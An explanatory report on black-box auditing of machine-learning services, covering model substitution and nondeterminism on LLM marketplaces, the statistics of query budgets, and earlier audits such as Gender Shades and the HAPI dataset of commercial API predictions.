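# Black-box auditing of machine-learning prediction marketplaces

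## What these marketplaces sell and what an outsider can observe

A black-box audit of a machine-learning service is a test that uses only what any customer can send and receive. The auditor submits inputs, records the outputs and anything the service attaches to them, and uses these records to infer which model produced them, how accurate it is, what data went into it, and whether the seller described it truthfully. The auditor cannot see the model's parameters, its training data or the seller's logs. In 2018 auditors applied the method to commercial face-analysis services, which take a photograph and return a label such as the person's gender. By 2026 they were applying it to large language models, which are programs that produce text. Companies sell access to these models by the request through an application programming interface (API), an internet address where a customer's software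 sends a prompt and receives an answer.

### The layers of the market

A developer trains a model, and a host runs it on its own machines. The developer of a closed model, whose parameters are kept secret, is usually also its host, sometimes alongside a large cloud company. For example, customers can buy OpenAI's GPT-4 from OpenAI or from Microsoft's Azure. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, many unrelated companies may compete to host the same model. A marketplace puts many models and hosts behind one interface and passes each request to one of them. A reseller sells access to another company's model under its own account, and some resellers, known as shadow APIs, hide their route to the model and get around regional limits. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that the customer identifies a model by a string of characters and gets text back, with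 nothing in the exchange to prove that the advertised model wrote it.

OpenRouter, a large marketplace, listed 342 models on 6 July 2026, and the 165 that Bruckner tested ran on the machines of 53 hosts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and is the unit that models read and write and that sellers bill by. Customers can sometimes reach the same host by more than one route. Until November 2026, they could reach the host Phala through OpenRouter or through Venice, a reseller with its own app and its own servers between the customer and Phala.

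Hosts of the same open-weight model do not sell the same service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of such hosts, found that two with equally long model lists could differ in the variants they offered, in speed and in context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts serving a fixed model on a fixed task and found that more expensive hosts were generally faster but hardly more accurate. The median correlation between price and delay was −0.61, and the correlation was negative in all 21 comparisons, while the correlation between price and accuracy was +0.05. A host saves money by running a smaller or compressed model, and Bruckner judges that the risk of detection has so far been low.

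### One request, from customer to host and back

A customer can request Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, through OpenRouter by sending the model's name, a prompt and optional settings such as a maximum length. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation, the marketplace scores each host on its effective price, speed, reliability, how often it turns requests away and how often it returns well-formed output. Hosts close to the best score share most of the traffic. For each request, the software picks a host at random in proportion to those shares, and if the request fails, it picks again from the rest. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' machines.

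An auditor has to switch most of this off. The request can name one host and forbid backups, which are allowed by default. The host's name may still be too broad, because the label "deepinfra" matches every endpoint that the host DeepInfra offers for a model. An endpoint is one address at which one host offers one named model, and selecting a single endpoint takes a narrower label, such as "deepinfra/turbo". Under default routing, a host that does not support a setting can still receive the request and ignore the setting. An auditor who asks for a fixed random seed may therefore get a normal-looking answer from a host that dropped the seed, unless the auditor also ticks the option that restricts the request to hosts supporting it.

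Responses include a good deal of information besides the answer. The table is based on OpenRouter's *API Reference*, plus the confidence score that older vision and classification services return.

| What comes back | Who supplies it | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Text, or a label | The model, through the host's software | Compare with a known answer or with a trusted copy |
| Confidence score or log-probabilities | The host, if it offers them | Read the model's probabilities directly, with fewer queries |
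| Model name | The host or marketplace | Spot a disclosed switch of model |
| Token counts and cost | The seller's meter | Recount, and look for text nobody asked for |
| Reason for stopping | The host; the marketplace standardises it | Tell a finished answer from a truncated or filtered one |
| System fingerprint | The host, optionally | Notice a change of configuration |
| Request identifier | The marketplace | Look up the stored record later |
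| Response time | The auditor's own clock | Compare speeds, look for stored answers |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. The stored record can be more informative than the reply. The documentation for *openrouter_api 0.7.0* on Docs.rs lists fields for the name of the host that handled the request, its delay and its generation time. All of this except the response time is the seller's own account of what it did.

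Many replies contain less than the table allows for. Emory's *LLM API Response* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's reply to a program that asked for a greeting. The reply gives the model's dated version, gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07, and leaves the log-probability and system-fingerprint fields empty. Its text is only "Hello World", but OpenAI billed for 203 output tokens, most of which were presumably reasoning that the model wrote before answering and that the interface withheld. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentProv* that when a model calls a tool, such as a search function, several widely used serving systems discard the text and return only the structured call.

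### What a model name covers

Some model names are designed to refer to different checkpoints (fixed sets of trained parameters) over time. A marketplace may list the same checkpoint as a dated snapshot, as a free version and as an alias ending in "-latest", and the alias will point to a different checkpoint once the developer releases one. Bruckner dropped all such aliases from his census for this reason. Nobody can say that a host has changed a model unless the model's name refers to a single checkpoint.

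Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes worse. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision, from 4-bit integers up to 32-bit floating point, and the list of permitted values includes "unknown". Customers who set no filter can get any of them. Whether a 4-bit copy counts as the same model depends on the definition an audit uses. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity as its family and size, so going from 16 bits to 4 does not count as a substitution. The same change is a deviation under a test that compares the exact distribution of answers. An endpoint can therefore pass the first kind of audit and fail the second, with both results correct, so a percentage of failing endpoints means little without the definition behind it.

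Hosts can also insert their own system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the customer's message. This shifts the answers even though the parameters are exactly as advertised. Wang and colleagues found that the shift can be large enough for text-based tests to wrongly indicate that an honest host has substituted the model. A customer can sometimes detect the insertion from the bill, for example when it lists 200 tokens for an 11-token message.

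A provider may also openly switch a request to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable models have automatic filters for dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a request in the company's apps triggers a filter, it goes by default to a less capable Opus model, and the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the same routing for cybersecurity and biology. *Day 0 Support*, a page by LiteLLM, which makes software that connects to many APIs, repeats Anthropic's estimate that this affects under 5% of Fable 5 sessions.

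On the API, by contrast, customers must opt in to have a fallback model answer a refused request, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*; otherwise they receive only the refusal. With fallback on, the reply includes the name of the model that answered and itemises each attempt for billing. After one switch, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the block that marks a handover, but their model field still gives the correct model. An auditor who ignores that field would record a documented safety measure as a covert substitution. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now logs both the requested model and the one that answered. Customers who use the API through a reseller see Anthropic's disclosure only if the reseller passes it on.

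The reverse also occurs, with one model appearing under two names. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Building on another model can be legitimate and documented. The same census placed Cogito v2.1 next to DeepSeek's models, and Cogito's developer states that it built on DeepSeek V3.

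### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, and repeats the process. The draw depends on a setting called temperature. With scores z and temperature T, token i has a probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and the leading token's probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. The full set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers is its output distribution, and a single reply is one sample from it.

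These distributions can be distinctive. Bruckner asked models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 most often returned 47, Llama 3.3 most often returned 53, and GPT-4o returned a mix of 42, 37 and 57. A pattern of answers that identifies a known model is called a fingerprint.

Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the randomness. Some models do not allow it (LiteLLM lists temperature among the settings that Claude Fable 5 does not accept), and answers still vary on those that do. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to how servers batch requests. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition affects its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers'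 requests together in a batch, and it splits up the additions differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last decimal places of the numbers used to choose a token, which changes the answer when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With low-level code rewritten to keep the order of additions the same at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. A host might not use such code because it is slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the run took 26 seconds with the ordinary code,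 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors also change the answers, and that models which reason at length are affected most, since a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

Short answers vary less. In Bruckner's census of one-word replies at temperature zero, 90.4% of the prompt-and-model combinations gave the same answer every time within one host, and 84.5% did so when he pooled hosts. Some hosts therefore consistently give one answer while others consistently give another, so a mismatch between two replies does not show that the models differ. An auditor has to collect many replies from each side and compare their distributions with an equality test, which makes the number of queries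 the main concern.

### How many queries an audit needs

A query budget is the number of requests an auditor can afford. How to spend it depends on where the noise comes from. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on a question into an average, which differs from question to question because some are harder, and a random part, which differs from one attempt to the next. If an auditor sends m prompts and takes k samples of each, the variance of the overall average is

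variance = (between-prompt variance) / m + (within-prompt variance) / (m × k)

New prompts often reduce the standard error more than repeated queries do, because repeats shrink only the part that comes from variation within prompts. For example, if a test has right-or-wrong answers and the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the average within-prompt variance is 1/6. Querying 1,000 different prompts once each then gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for querying 100 prompts ten times each.

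New prompts do not always reduce noise more than repeats of the same prompts. If the auditor sends the same prompts to the audited endpoint and to the reference (the trusted copy or official endpoint that serves as the standard), prompt difficulty affects both sets of results and partly cancels when they are subtracted. For a perfectly faithful endpoint it cancels completely, leaving only the randomness of individual replies, so a repeat reduces the noise as much as a new prompt does. New prompts still have one advantage, since a deviation may show up on some subjects and not on others. Where a host returns log-probabilities, using them removes the variance from random replies for answers one token long. Evan Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero for this purpose. In one of his examples it triples the between-prompt variance, because a model with a 55% chance of answering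 correctly now always succeeds and one with a 45% chance always fails.

The size of the difference an auditor is after matters more than anything else. Two error rates enter the calculation. The false-positive rate is how often a test flags a faithful endpoint, and power is how often it flags one that does differ. For independent queries scored right or wrong, with true accuracies p and q, the number needed on each side is about

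n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. Telling an accuracy of 84% from one of 80% takes about 1,440 queries per side. Because the gap enters as a square, half the gap requires roughly four times the queries. An audit of 100 questions that finds "no significant difference" has therefore said almost nothing about a loss of four points.

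That formula assumes the questions are independent. Results on ten questions about one passage, or on one question in ten languages, are somewhat correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Evan Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one, which is equivalent to losing nearly nine tenths of the sample.

An auditor who sends 300 queries and never sees a certain fault can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, though it may not be zero. If the rate were 1%, 300 queries would show no fault only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049). In general, an auditor who sees no fault can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3 divided by the number of queries.

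That limit matters because a dishonest host need not replace every answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe what a customer receives as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here P is the output distribution of the advertised model, R is that of a cheaper one, and ε is the share of requests that go to the cheaper one. Full substitution means ε = 1, and dilution means any value between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 5% and an auditor can recognise every substituted answer. With sixty queries, the auditor will still miss the substitution about 5% of the time, since 0.95 to the power 60 is 0.046. If only half of the substituted answers are recognisable, that rises to about 22%, and the auditor needs about 120 queries to bring it back to 5%. Zhang and colleagues first run a small pilot on labelled models to estimate how recognisable the substitute is, then fix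 the number of queries before testing the suspect endpoint. Fixing the number beforehand also stops an auditor from querying until something suspicious turns up. On pairs of commercial models that they judged distinguishable from the pilot, their test detected 30% dilution with an average power of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

Auditing a whole marketplace raises the chance of a false alarm. Anyone who tests 31 faithful endpoints at the 5% level should expect one or two to fail, and has about an 80% chance of at least one failure, so a single failure is weak evidence that a host has deviated. Bruckner cites an audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models deviated from the developer's parameters. If all 31 had been faithful and the tests independent, the probability of that many failures would have been less than one in a million. To judge individual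 hosts, auditors usually divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.16%, and send more queries to recover the lost power.

When cheating is rare, even a fairly good test can flag more faithful endpoints than impostors. Bruckner's full set of 40 prompts reaches an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly flags 7.3% of faithful endpoints and misses 7.3% of impostors. If 50 endpoints in 1,000 were impostors, the test would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 faithful ones. A flag is therefore a reason to send more queries to that endpoint.

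### Price, rate limits and terms of service

Whether an auditor can afford this many queries depends mostly on the length of the answers. Bruckner collected 326,047 replies for $34.44, or about 2,000 replies per model for 21 cents, because he asked for only one word each time. Tests that need long answers from expensive models cost far more. At Claude Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 1,440 queries with 300-token prompts and 1,000-token answers cost about $76, excluding any queries to a reference. A research group can afford that once, but a customer who wants to check every endpoint every week cannot.

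Auditors' budgets limit which models they test and how thoroughly. Bruckner halved the samples for most of the costliest models and left out one that cost $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. He also excluded endpoints available only on free plans, because their daily request caps made running the full set of prompts impractical. His method needs a direct one-word reply, so he had to leave out models that always reason before answering, which include many of the most capable closed models.

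Contracts also restrict testing. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing ones, and Anthropic runs a filter that blocks such requests. The company says this filter sometimes catches harmless machine-learning work. Another filter blocks prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, which an auditor might well want to see. Anthropic bills for both kinds of refusal even when the model has produced no output, and every refusal counts against the customer's rate limit. Bruckner holds that ordinary chat requests within a paid quota raise no issue of consent. Consent is less settled for audits that plant fake secrets in prompts to check a host's promise not to keep them.

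### Five levels of claim

An auditor's finding does not necessarily justify an accusation, as one pair of endpoints in Bruckner's census shows. Two hosts, Cloudflare and Parasail, both offered Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B. Bruckner measured the difference between their answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap) and got 0.716. The difference is typically 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between two different models.

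The lowest level is observed behaviour, meaning the answers that particular endpoints gave to particular prompts on particular days. Saved records are enough to support claims at this level, but only about the requests they contain. A host that recognised published test prompts could send those to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheap one. Bruckner's defence is to vary the prompts' wording at the time of the audit, though he has not yet tested how well the fingerprints work on reworded prompts.

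The next claim, difference, is that the two output distributions are not the same. Testing it requires an estimate of how much a single endpoint varies from itself, and 0.716 against 0.140 leaves little doubt. The comparison does not show which of the two hosts departs from Meta's model, or whether both do. How much a difference matters also depends on the sensitivity of the test. Bruckner counted ten of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model as anomalous, because they lay farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of their 15 pairs and attributed the differences to quantization and low-level code, so their test was probably detecting ordinary engineering choices.

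To support a claim about which model each host is running, the auditor needs a reference copy of Llama 3.2 3B and fingerprints of the likely substitutes. The auditor can get the reference copy because the model's parameters are public. If Parasail's answers matched the reference and Cloudflare's matched some other model, that would support the claim. If a host's answers matched no candidate well, the auditor still wouldn't know which model it was running.

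The cause of a deviation is harder to establish. Lower precision, an inserted system prompt, an outdated version or a wrongly formatted prompt could each change the answers. An auditor can try these one by one on the reference copy to see which reproduces the deviation, but more than one may do so. The host can often easily explain the cause, if it chooses to, but when a marketplace or reseller is also involved, another party may have made the change.

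Queries cannot establish intent, meaning that someone knew the customer was getting something else and sold it anyway. Zhang and colleagues list misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes of the same substitution, and all three can produce identical text. Telling them apart requires contracts, invoices, internal messages or a witness. Bruckner therefore reports his anomalies as statistical statements about distributions, prints the innocent explanations next to them, and publishes the raw data so that the companies he names can contest the measurements.

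## Early audits of vision, speech and text services with labelled data

Before companies sold text from language models, most of their machine-learning services returned a label from a short list, such as the gender of a face, the digit in a recording or the sentiment of a review. An auditor who knows the right label can score each answer without a trusted copy of the model. From 2017 to 2022, researchers used this method to test whether services made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and whether their accuracy changed without notice. Many of the services have changed since then, and IBM has withdrawn its face-analysis service, so the error rates from these audits describe products of that period.

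### Error rates by gender and skin type

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They ran the tests in April and May 2017 on Microsoft's and IBM's services and on Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. None of the services' documentation gave results on a standard test set or described the training data, and the terms for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

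Public face datasets of the time contained too few darker-skinned women to measure errors on them. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government dataset, and 86% of the people in Adience, a dataset for gender and age classification, had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin, because all six countries had many women in parliament. Official portraits are easy to classify because the subject cooperates, faces the camera and has a neutral or smiling expression.

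Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest) and which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", so a labelling error of one type changes a person's group only if it confuses III with IV. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the services returned only two. The companies did not document whether their labels meant gender identity or biological sex.

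| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Each percentage is the share of a group's faces that the service mislabelled. The paper defines its error rate differently, as one minus the positive predictive value, but the numbers add up only as shares of each group. A company that published only the bottom row could have advertised an accuracy of 88% to 94%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set but 61% to 72% of the errors.

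The groups are small, but the gaps are far too large to be sampling noise. IBM's 34.7% error rate on darker-skinned women has a 95% margin of about plus or minus six points, and Microsoft's zero errors on 385 lighter-skinned men imply a true rate below about 0.8% on similar portraits. The data are insufficient to rank IBM against Face++ on darker-skinned women, since their results differ by at most one face.

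Poor photographs could have produced the same gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which had similar resolution to the European ones and included people of both skin types. Among those 437 people, Microsoft mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The rates for darker-skinned women were 36.0% at Face++ and 33.1% at IBM, close to those for the full set. Differences between the parliaments' photographs therefore probably don't explain the gap. The comparison is weaker for lighter-skinned women, because the South African set has only about 27 of them. No service mislabelled any of these women, but a true error rate of up to about 10% could easily give that result.

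### The re-audit of named and unnamed companies

The researchers had sent the three companies the results in December 2017, two months before publication. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

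The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, roughly the same as the rates for Microsoft, Face++ and IBM a year earlier. Overall error rates were 8.7% for Amazon and 6.6% for Kairos.

Raji and Buolamwini took the contrast between the companies named in the first audit and the two that were not, Amazon and Kairos, as evidence that publicly naming companies makes them act. The timing is consistent with this, and the largest gains came in the group that the first audit had singled out. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may also have improved. Two companies are also a small comparison group, and Kairos already knew of the problem, having publicly engaged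 with the first audit. The re-audit shows that the named companies improved on this test, but not how much they would have improved without the publicity.

The scoring rules also affected the results. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, whereas the re-audit used whichever label had the higher score. The re-audit also left out photographs in which a service found no face, so failing to detect some people would not have raised a service's error rate.

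After gender classification improved, other face recognition tasks still had uneven error rates across racial groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, including on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

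### Why the error rates do not reveal the cause

The companies may have trained their models on too few darker-skinned women, just as the public face sets contained too few. The 2017 results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because other causes would produce the same error rates. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. Skin type may also correlate with face shapes, hairstyles or makeup that the models rely on. Buolamwini and Gebru raised this last possibility and did not claim that skin colour alone was responsible.

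The seller's choice of cut-off could also explain the difference in error rates. A classifier usually computes a score, and the company decides how high it must be for the service to return "male". Face++ mislabelled 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, a pattern that too low a cut-off would produce. Raising it would have corrected the labels of some women but mislabelled some men. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so outsiders could not try another cut-off. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was near 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women.

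In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested some of these explanations by editing the parliamentary portraits. Changing the skin type while keeping the other features fixed had little effect on the classifier's answers, and cropping out the hair did not remove the gap in accuracy. Their analysis pointed instead to differences in lip, eye and cheek structure. They also found that the classifier treated lip and eye makeup as strong signs of a woman.

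*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) concludes that skin type probably did not cause the unequal accuracy in Gender Shades, although it notes that Muthukumar and colleagues had experimented on an open-source classifier. That inference is weak, since the commercial models may have relied on different features. Results on hair also differ between experiments. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who altered one facial attribute at a time and found that hair length, age and facial hair biased the answers, but skin colour did not.

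An auditor could run such experiments on a commercial service, since they require only edited photographs and more queries. The experiments would show which features change the service's answer, but not why the model came to depend on them. To test the training-data explanation, someone would have to inspect the data, or retrain the model on a different mix of faces and measure the errors again. IBM and Microsoft emphasised data in their public statements about the 2018 updates, but outsiders could not separate the effect of new data from that of a new training method.

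### Measuring a change as a shift in the confusion matrix

The companies named in Gender Shades announced their improvements, but services often change without announcement. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent the same labelled items to the same services in spring 2020 and spring 2021. They tested three commercial services for each of three tasks (recognising sentiment in text, emotion in faces and words in speech), using twelve public test sets in all. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and test set. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20 points.

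Overall accuracy can hide what changed. IBM's speech service lost seven points on another set of spoken digits, AudioMNIST, and one major reason was that it now often heard "four" as "five". Chen and colleagues therefore compared confusion matrices. A confusion matrix has one row for each true label and one column for each label the service can return, and each cell gives the share of all test items with that combination:

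C(i, j) = probability that the true label is i and the service returns j

The shift is the new matrix minus the old one. A made-up example with 50% positive and 50% negative reviews looks like this:

| True label | Returned "positive", before → after | Returned "negative", before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48.25% → 47.25% | 1.75% → 2.75% |
| Negative | 11% → 8% | 39% → 42% |

The correct answers are on the diagonal, so the change in accuracy is −1 + 3 = 2 points. The other cells show that the service got better at recognising complaints and slightly worse at recognising praise. A company looking for unhappy customers would welcome the update, but it might not suit one collecting favourable quotations. Amazon's real service changed in a similar way on Yelp reviews, with correct answers rising by 2.7 points on negative reviews and falling by 0.6 points on positive ones. Chen and colleagues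 suggest that Amazon may have retrained its model with more negative texts, but the matrix is not enough to confirm that.

The method needs a fixed list of labels, so it does not apply directly to free text. This is one reason the later dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse was harder to settle.

### Choosing which item to query next

An auditor who has last year's confusion matrix and a large labelled test set could send every item again, but each query costs money. Picking items at random wastes many queries on items with predictable answers. If a service always recognises "one" and often misidentifies "four", a few recordings of "one" are enough, and the rest of the budget should go to "four".

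Chen and colleagues' algorithm, MASA, divides the test items into groups by their true label and by difficulty. The confidence of a cheap open model can serve as a rough measure of difficulty. For each group, MASA estimates an uncertainty σ, where σ² is the probability that two items drawn at random from the group get different labels from the service. It is zero if the service gives the whole group one label and largest if the answers are evenly spread. MASA first queries two items from every group. It then repeatedly selects the group with the highest value of

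(p / N) × (σ + (a / N)^(1/4))

and sends a random item from it. Here p is the group's share of the test set, N is the number of queries the group has already had, and a is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 1. The last term is large when N is small, which keeps MASA from abandoning a group because its first few answers happened to agree. After each reply, MASA updates N and σ for that group. When the budget runs out, it weights each group's answers by the group's share of the test set, adds them up and subtracts the old matrix.

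With perfect knowledge of the uncertainties, the best number of queries for a group would be proportional to p × σ. Suppose the reviews in the example fall into four groups of equal size:

| Group | Correct after the update | σ | Best split of 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positive | 99% | 0.14 | 100 |
| Hard positive | 90% | 0.42 | 301 |
| Easy negative | 98% | 0.20 | 140 |
| Hard negative | 70% | 0.65 | 459 |

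After 50 queries per group, if the estimates of σ are correct, the formula gives 0.0051 for the hard negatives, 0.0040 for the hard positives and less than 0.003 for the two easy groups, so MASA queries a hard negative next. Each query lowers that group's value, and if its estimated σ stays the same, the group gets 13 queries in a row before the hard positives have the higher value. The best split of 1,000 queries has the same expected error as an equal split of about 1,320, so it needs about a quarter fewer queries.

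In the 12 real cases of change, the reduction in queries compared with uniform sampling was much larger, from 51% to 94%. To estimate the change in Google's service on AudioMNIST to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, MASA needed 1,100 queries, compared with 18,500 for uniform sampling. (The error is the square root of the summed squared errors in all the cells.) For Amazon's service on film reviews, where the reduction was smallest, MASA needed 10,300 queries and uniform sampling needed 20,800.

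These percentages partly reflect how Chen and colleagues decided that a method had made enough queries. For MASA, they calculated a limit on the error from the estimated uncertainties. For uniform sampling, they used a general limit that depends only on the number of queries and ignores how predictable most of the answers are. They also compared the errors at equal budgets, and MASA's were often about ten times smaller, so the different limits do not fully explain its advantage.

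Some of the savings are also theoretical. *HAPI* (2022), a larger follow-up by Chen, Jin and colleagues, lists 2,000 recordings in DIGIT, a set of spoken digits. MASA needed between 3,300 and 4,200 queries on it and uniform sampling needed 17,000, so an auditor would do better to send every recording once. On AudioMNIST, which has 30,000 recordings, MASA would lower the bill for Google's service from $111 to under $7 at the prices *HAPI* lists. Amazon's text service is listed at less than a dollar per 10,000 queries, so an auditor could send the whole dataset.

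### Three years of recorded predictions

HAPI (History of APIs) is a public dataset of 1,761,417 predictions from commercial services, collected from 2020 to 2022. That total counts each item in the classification sets once for each of the three services that labelled it. It excludes the repeat measurements in later years and three other tasks: tagging objects in images, reading text in photographs, and finding names in documents. With those tasks, the dataset covers 63 pairs of service and test set, and performance changed in more than 60% of them.

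Some changes were improvements, some were losses, and some later reversed, as these accuracies show:

| Service and test set | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech, AudioMNIST | 98.3% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| IBM speech, short commands | 80.6% | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| Google speech, DIGIT | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Microsoft speech, DIGIT | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Amazon sentiment, Yelp | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
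| Google facial emotion, EXPW | 66.3% | 65.2% | 65.2% |

IBM's seven-point loss on AudioMNIST had disappeared by May 2022. A customer who compared only 2020 with 2022 would have seen no problem, and annual tests cannot show how long the loss lasted. The largest loss was in image tagging, where the accuracy of Everypixel, a smaller company, fell from 47% to 27% on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. This put Everypixel behind Google. A service could also improve on one dataset and get worse on another. Google's image-tagging accuracy fell by 1 point on PASCAL and rose by 3.7 on MIR. Prices hardly changed in these years, so customers could not have inferred these changes in accuracy from them.

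A service's accuracy could stay nearly the same while many of its labels changed. About 10% of Amazon's labels for film reviews changed, but its accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. With two possible labels, every changed answer is either a correction or a new error, so a one-point loss means that about 4.5% of the reviews became right and 5.5% became wrong. A customer whose software depends on particular answers would notice a change ten times larger than the accuracy figure implies. At least for some services, the changes were not the ordinary randomness that language models have. Baidu's sentiment service returned identical labels for all four of its test sets in all three years.

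Confidence scores also moved when the labels stayed the same, a change that an audit recording only labels would miss. Chen and colleagues measured this only on items that had received the same label on both dates. On DIGIT, Microsoft's average confidence rose by 31.7 points from 2020 to 2021, although its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. A call centre might accept any transcription with a confidence above 90% and send the rest to a person. After an update like Microsoft's, it would accept many recordings that a person used to check, even though accuracy had not improved. After a fall in confidence, it would pay people to check transcriptions that it used to accept.

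### Gaps between groups over time

Chen and colleagues measured disparity as the accuracy for the best-served group minus that for the worst-served group. On DIGIT, whose speakers have American, French or German accents, all three speech services had a gap. Google had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap in 2020, and its gap grew as its accuracy rose. Microsoft's image tagging was the most accurate on COCO but had the largest gap by gender, which widened as accuracy improved by 10 points. After Gender Shades, the gains in the face services had gone mostly to the worst-served group, but these later updates show that accuracy can improve without that group gaining the most.

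The gap can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Microsoft's accuracy on AudioMNIST changed by less than 0.3 points, but its gap between accents changed by more than 3 points. IBM's gap on the same dataset varied between 5 and 20 points. These figures are less certain than those from Gender Shades because AudioMNIST has 15 accent groups. The difference between the highest and lowest of 15 noisy estimates will usually be above zero even if the service treats every accent equally, and this difference grows as the groups get smaller. Gaps that persist across several tasks and years are better evidence of unequal treatment than the size of any one gap.

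### Errors in the labels and exposure to public test sets

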